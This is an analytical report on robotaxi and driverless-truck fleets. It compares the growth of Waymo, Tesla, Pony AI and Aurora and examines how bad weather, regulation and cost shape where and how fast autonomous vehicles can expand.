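
| Operator | Where | Vehicles | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US cities | 4,488 (November recall) | Just over 500,000 paid rides a week in November, about 3.9 million miles a week in spring |
| Tesla | Eight cities without monitors, Bay Area with them | 1,507 registered in Texas on 17 November | 10 million miles in total by 2 December, possibly including supervised ones |
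| Baidu's Apollo Go | 30 cities worldwide, some only for testing | – | 21 million miles from July to September |
| Pony AI | China, with trials abroad | 2,768 on 30 September | – |
| WeRide | Over 60 cities in 13 countries | More than 1,800 on 31 July | – |

Baidu (2026) calls its miles "autonomous" without saying how many were driverless, so they are not directly comparable with Waymo's. The source for WeRide's fleet is *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Pony AI plans to have 3,500 robotaxis by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and would have to add 732 in three months to get there.

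Tesla's registered fleet in Texas has grown fastest. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 cars on the state register in late May and 1,302 on 10 November. A week later Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). But a registered car may not be carrying passengers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late November the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, but riders had logged only 518 of them.

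Tesla's mileage figure needs similar caution. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether its 10 million miles include supervised driving. Its driverless total was nearly 2 million at the end of September. To add 8 million in nine weeks, some 1,300 cars would each have had to drive about 100 miles a day. That is possible, since Waymo's cars average more, but Hale's count suggests that many of Tesla's cars were idle, so the 10 million probably includes miles driven with a monitor on board.

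Waymo's growth has slowed this year. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 (TechCrunch, cited in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*) to 400,000 in February 2026 (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026), doubling every seven months on average. From February to November, weekly rides grew by only about a quarter, a pace at which doubling takes more than two years.

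The number of cities rose faster, from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 cities, though Infobae reports that Waymo planned to add more than 20 in 2026. In September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo was gradually admitting customers who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

California still accounts for roughly 70% of Waymo's rides, so one state's weather and regulators affect most of the company's business. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 357,000 a week.

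Fleets can grow quickly while safety improves slowly because growth only requires a crash rate that regulators, insurers and passengers accept, and Waymo's is already far below that of human drivers. But the number of failures then rises with the fleet. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars are involved in about 2.6 such crashes a week, and twice the mileage at the same rate would bring about five. In the long-tail model with s = 2, a fleet that doubles both its yearly and its total mileage meets 29% fewer never-seen situations per mile, but 2 × 0.71 = 1.4 times as many a year. The public therefore sees more incidents even as each car improves, and a series of incidents, not the crash rate, led California to ban Waymo from freeways.

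### Three ways to deal with the weather

A company can choose to operate only where and when conditions suit its cars. Tesla mostly does this, and it told its first Austin riders in 2025 that bad weather might limit the service. Of Waymo's 15 cities, only Denver regularly gets heavy snow. 虎嗅网 reports that Pony AI's cars first covered their own running costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, both subtropical. The market a company gives up this way is smaller than it sounds, because the Sun Belt, the band of southern states from California to Florida, has over half the US population, according to Aurora (2026). Warm places also flood, though. The six cities where Waymo's service was listed as paused in May were all southern, and Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) gives the same number.

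Pausing service in bad weather, as Waymo did in the storms of 2026, lets a company enter a city before its cars can handle the worst weather there. The cars earn nothing while parked, but the company still pays for them, their depots and its staff. Passengers lose the service on the days when other ways of travelling are worst. Waymo can now send a replacement car when a trip is interrupted, according to the California Public Utilities Commission, but that doesn't help when the whole fleet stops.

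Proving that the cars can drive in all weather is the most expensive option upfront. It requires sensor heating and cleaning, software for slippery roads, and perhaps years of driving to collect enough miles in snow. Aurora has made the most progress on this for rain, and Waymo is running winter tests to do the same for snow.

Waymo combines these approaches by expanding mostly in warm cities, pausing there when storms come, and testing for winter in Denver. Pony AI may soon provide evidence from another cold city. In September it began driverless trips for invited passengers in Zagreb, where it snows in winter.

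### A year in Phoenix and a year in Boston

To estimate how much service a fleet would lose by pausing for bad weather, suppose it stops for the whole day whenever at least 0.1 inches (2.5 mm) of snow or one inch (25 mm) of rain falls. Phoenix averages about 7 inches of rain a year and no measurable snow, according to the US government's climate normals for 1991 to 2020. It therefore averages at most seven days a year with an inch of rain, and probably only one or two. Boston averages about 23 days a year with at least 0.1 inches of snow and roughly ten with an inch of rain.

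| | Phoenix | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Snow days | 0 | 23 |
| Days with heavy rain | 1–2 | About 10 |
| Service days lost | 1–2 | About 33 |
| Share of the year | Under 1% | 9% |
| Service days lost if half the snow days cost an extra day for clearing | 1–2 | About 45 (12%) |

A fleet that operates 332 days a year instead of 365 spreads its fixed costs over fewer days, which raises them by about 10% per day of service. Many companies could absorb that increase, but the lost days are not spread evenly. About 21 of Boston's 23 snow days fall between December and March, so in those months snow alone would stop the fleet on about one day in six.

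The rule is crude. A light dusting of snow on a salted road may melt within an hour, and a fleet that stopped only while snow was falling would lose fewer hours. The rule also leaves out ice that forms on dry days.

For a household that wants to give up its car, losing driverless service for one or two days a year in Phoenix hardly matters, since a private car can spend that long being repaired. In Boston, someone who commutes 230 days a year would lose service on about 21 of them. If keeping an old car as a backup costs $4,000 a year, that is $190 for each lost day. A human-driven taxi would be much cheaper, but on a snowy day everyone who depends on the driverless fleet needs one at the same time. A city whose fleet gives 100,000 rides a day would need enough human drivers to replace all of them on 33 days a year, and would have little work for those drivers on the other 332.

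Few taxi companies would pay for that, so the backup would mostly be people's own cars, plus buses and trains. In a snowy city, a driverless fleet that pauses in bad weather would first replace second cars, taxi rides and trips home after drinking. It would only supplement the main family car until it could run on nearly every day when people have to travel.

### Driverless trucks

Aurora says bad weather constrained its driverless trucks in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025, which gave it a stronger reason than the taxi companies to deal with weather. If the trucks had been parked for all of that time, their fixed cost per working hour would have been 67% higher than for trucks that never stopped.

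Aurora removed the limits one release at a time. It launched in April 2025 between Dallas and Houston, then validated driving at night. The route from Fort Worth to El Paso also required it to validate driving in dust storms. Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* reports that the trucks' combined sensors have twice the range of cameras in dense dust, and lists driving in rain and heavy wind for the software release planned for January 2026. That forecast was one of the few about driverless vehicles and weather to come true almost on schedule. In February 2026, after more than four million tests, Aurora announced that its trucks could drive through rain, fog and heavy wind without a driver.

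The announcement does not mean that the trucks can drive in any rain or fog. In May, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still listed complex highway construction zones and more severe rain among the conditions Aurora was validating. Aurora has not said how dense a fog its trucks can handle. The new hardware has a lidar with a range of 1 km in clear air, which gives a truck more than 34 seconds to react at highway speed. But by the range equation used earlier, fog with 50 m visibility would cut that range to about 50 m. A loaded truck that brakes at 3 metres per second squared would have to stay below about 57 km/h (36 mph) to stop within that distance. The new hardware also cleans its sensors better, which probably helps more in spray than the longer range does.

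Aurora's safety record is also too short to show much. By April 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven 370,000 driverless miles with no collision that the company attributes to its system. Nationally, 3.3 vehicles are in police-reported crashes per million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.2 crashes over the same distance and would have none about 30% of the time. Aurora's result is even less surprising because highway driving is safer than average and the company leaves out crashes it blames on others.

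Aurora is expanding across the southern states, on routes from Phoenix to Dallas and Houston, and its plan does not yet include snow. It aims to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. According to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026), its managers said in October that late hardware and quality checks had slowed assembly, and that they expected to reach the target production rate by early December. If Aurora misses the target, the cause will probably be factory delays, not weather.

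### Cars for private buyers

Weather is one reason Level 3 cars, which need a person ready to take over, have been a poor product. S&P Global describes early German systems that cost €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and at up to 60 km/h. If a commuter spends 200 hours a year on motorways, can use the system for a fifth of that time and keeps the car for five years, a €6,500 system costs about €32 per hour of automated driving.

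Carmakers are retreating from Level 3. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. Liability is another reason, because the maker is responsible while a Level 3 system drives, whereas the driver is responsible with Level 2. S&P Global forecasts that advanced Level 2 systems will spread much faster than Level 3 between 2026 and 2030, but expects cheaper sensors and better software to make later Level 3 cars more viable.

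Tesla is trying to skip Level 3. It has begun to invite selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to deliver the first ones in December, mainly in Austin. Because the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, weather limits are more serious for an owner than for a taxi passenger. If the software will not drive through a flooded district, nobody can drive the car home. For this reason, a snowy region would probably first want driverless cars that people can also drive.

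### What regulators require

California has the most detailed rules. Each company declares its operational design domain, including the weather its cars can handle, and the DMV must approve any expansion before the cars use it. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, speed or operating weather if it has safety concerns (Cannon, 2026, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). The freeway ban on Waymo shows how such a restriction can work.

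The rules also require an ordinary car to cover 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can move on to driverless testing, and a heavy truck 500,000. Miles from other states can count towards a truck's total if the conditions were comparable, but at least 100,000 must be on California's public roads. Cannon mentions no separate quota for rain or fog, so a company could in principle collect nearly all its miles on dry days. Local officials can now order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, and the cars must leave within two minutes. That could help in a flood if the cars can still find a passable way out.

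Approving passenger service also takes time. The California Public Utilities Commission accepted Waymo's larger area nearly nine months after the DMV did, compared with two months for the previous expansion. In that time, its staff asked how Waymo would protect passengers during major disruptions. Cities have no veto over the decision. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the power cut in San Francisco, but the staff rejected the objection because they considered it a matter for the DMV or for future rules.

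Federal law sets no weather limits for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA mostly acts after something goes wrong, as it did with the floods. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would create federal safety standards for automated driving. A House subcommittee forwarded it in February, but it has not become law. According to Aurora's letter to shareholders, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, wants "one American standard" for all states. A single standard would speed up expansion, but if it overrode state rules, it could take away California's power to restrict a fleet in bad weather.

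Most countries in Europe, and many elsewhere, follow UN vehicle regulations. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 and now allows speeds of up to 130 km/h with automated lane changes, but each country has to write it into national law before such systems can be used on its roads. Few have done so, and S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany. For cars with no human fallback, a UN expert group endorsed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and planned to send it to the full forum (WP.29) for a vote in June. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to prove that their systems are safe in the conditions they declare, rather than meet a fixed limit for rain or fog. The slow spread of Regulation 157 suggests that a UN vote alone would allow these cars on few roads.

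### How fast could it go?

In a survey the consultancy McKinsey published in January 2024, 86 industry decision-makers expected Level 4 robotaxis to be available on a large scale by 2030 and fully driverless trucks to become viable between 2028 and 2031. These dates were two or three years later than those in the previous survey, in 2021, so the expected wait had barely shortened. Most respondents worked in the industry, and the survey came before the growth of 2025 and 2026, so it is better evidence of how such forecasts slip than of when the vehicles will arrive.

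Waymo's own growth gives a wider range of dates. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars drive about 200 million, or 0.006% of that. Reaching 1% would take a 165-fold increase, a little over seven doublings. If Waymo's mileage doubled every seven months, as its weekly rides did until February, it would reach 1% in late 2030. If it doubled every 28 months, roughly the pace since then, it would take until about 2043. Other companies would add to the total, but no fleet is likely to keep growing at either pace for that long.

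The case for a faster arrival rests on cost as much as on safety. 虎嗅网 reports that the parts for Pony AI's newest driving system cost 70% less than those of the previous one. The company also says that insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate crashes, so lower premiums are useful evidence of safety, though premiums also depend on competition and on what the policy covers. Tesla can already build Cybercabs faster than it puts them to work. Aurora lifted its main weather limits less than a year after its launch, in a region with more than half the country's people. If companies learned to handle snow as quickly as they did rain, weather would delay driverless cars in most cities by only a few years.

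But growth has so far come with large losses. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, calculates that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and smaller businesses, lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, so it can afford to lose money for some time, but investors have to believe that the losses will shrink.

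The limits on where the cars may drive also reduce what each one earns. A 15-mile airport trip with 12 miles on a freeway takes about 22 minutes at 55 mph on the freeway and 20 mph on streets. On streets alone it takes 45 minutes, so each car can make only about half as many of these trips in a day. A freeway ban that lasts into 2027 could therefore cost Waymo more in California than a winter of storms. In cities such as Boston or Minneapolis, the storms would probably cost more. A company there would have to solve the freeway problem, show that its cars can drive safely in snow, and still decide on how many of the worst days to suspend service.
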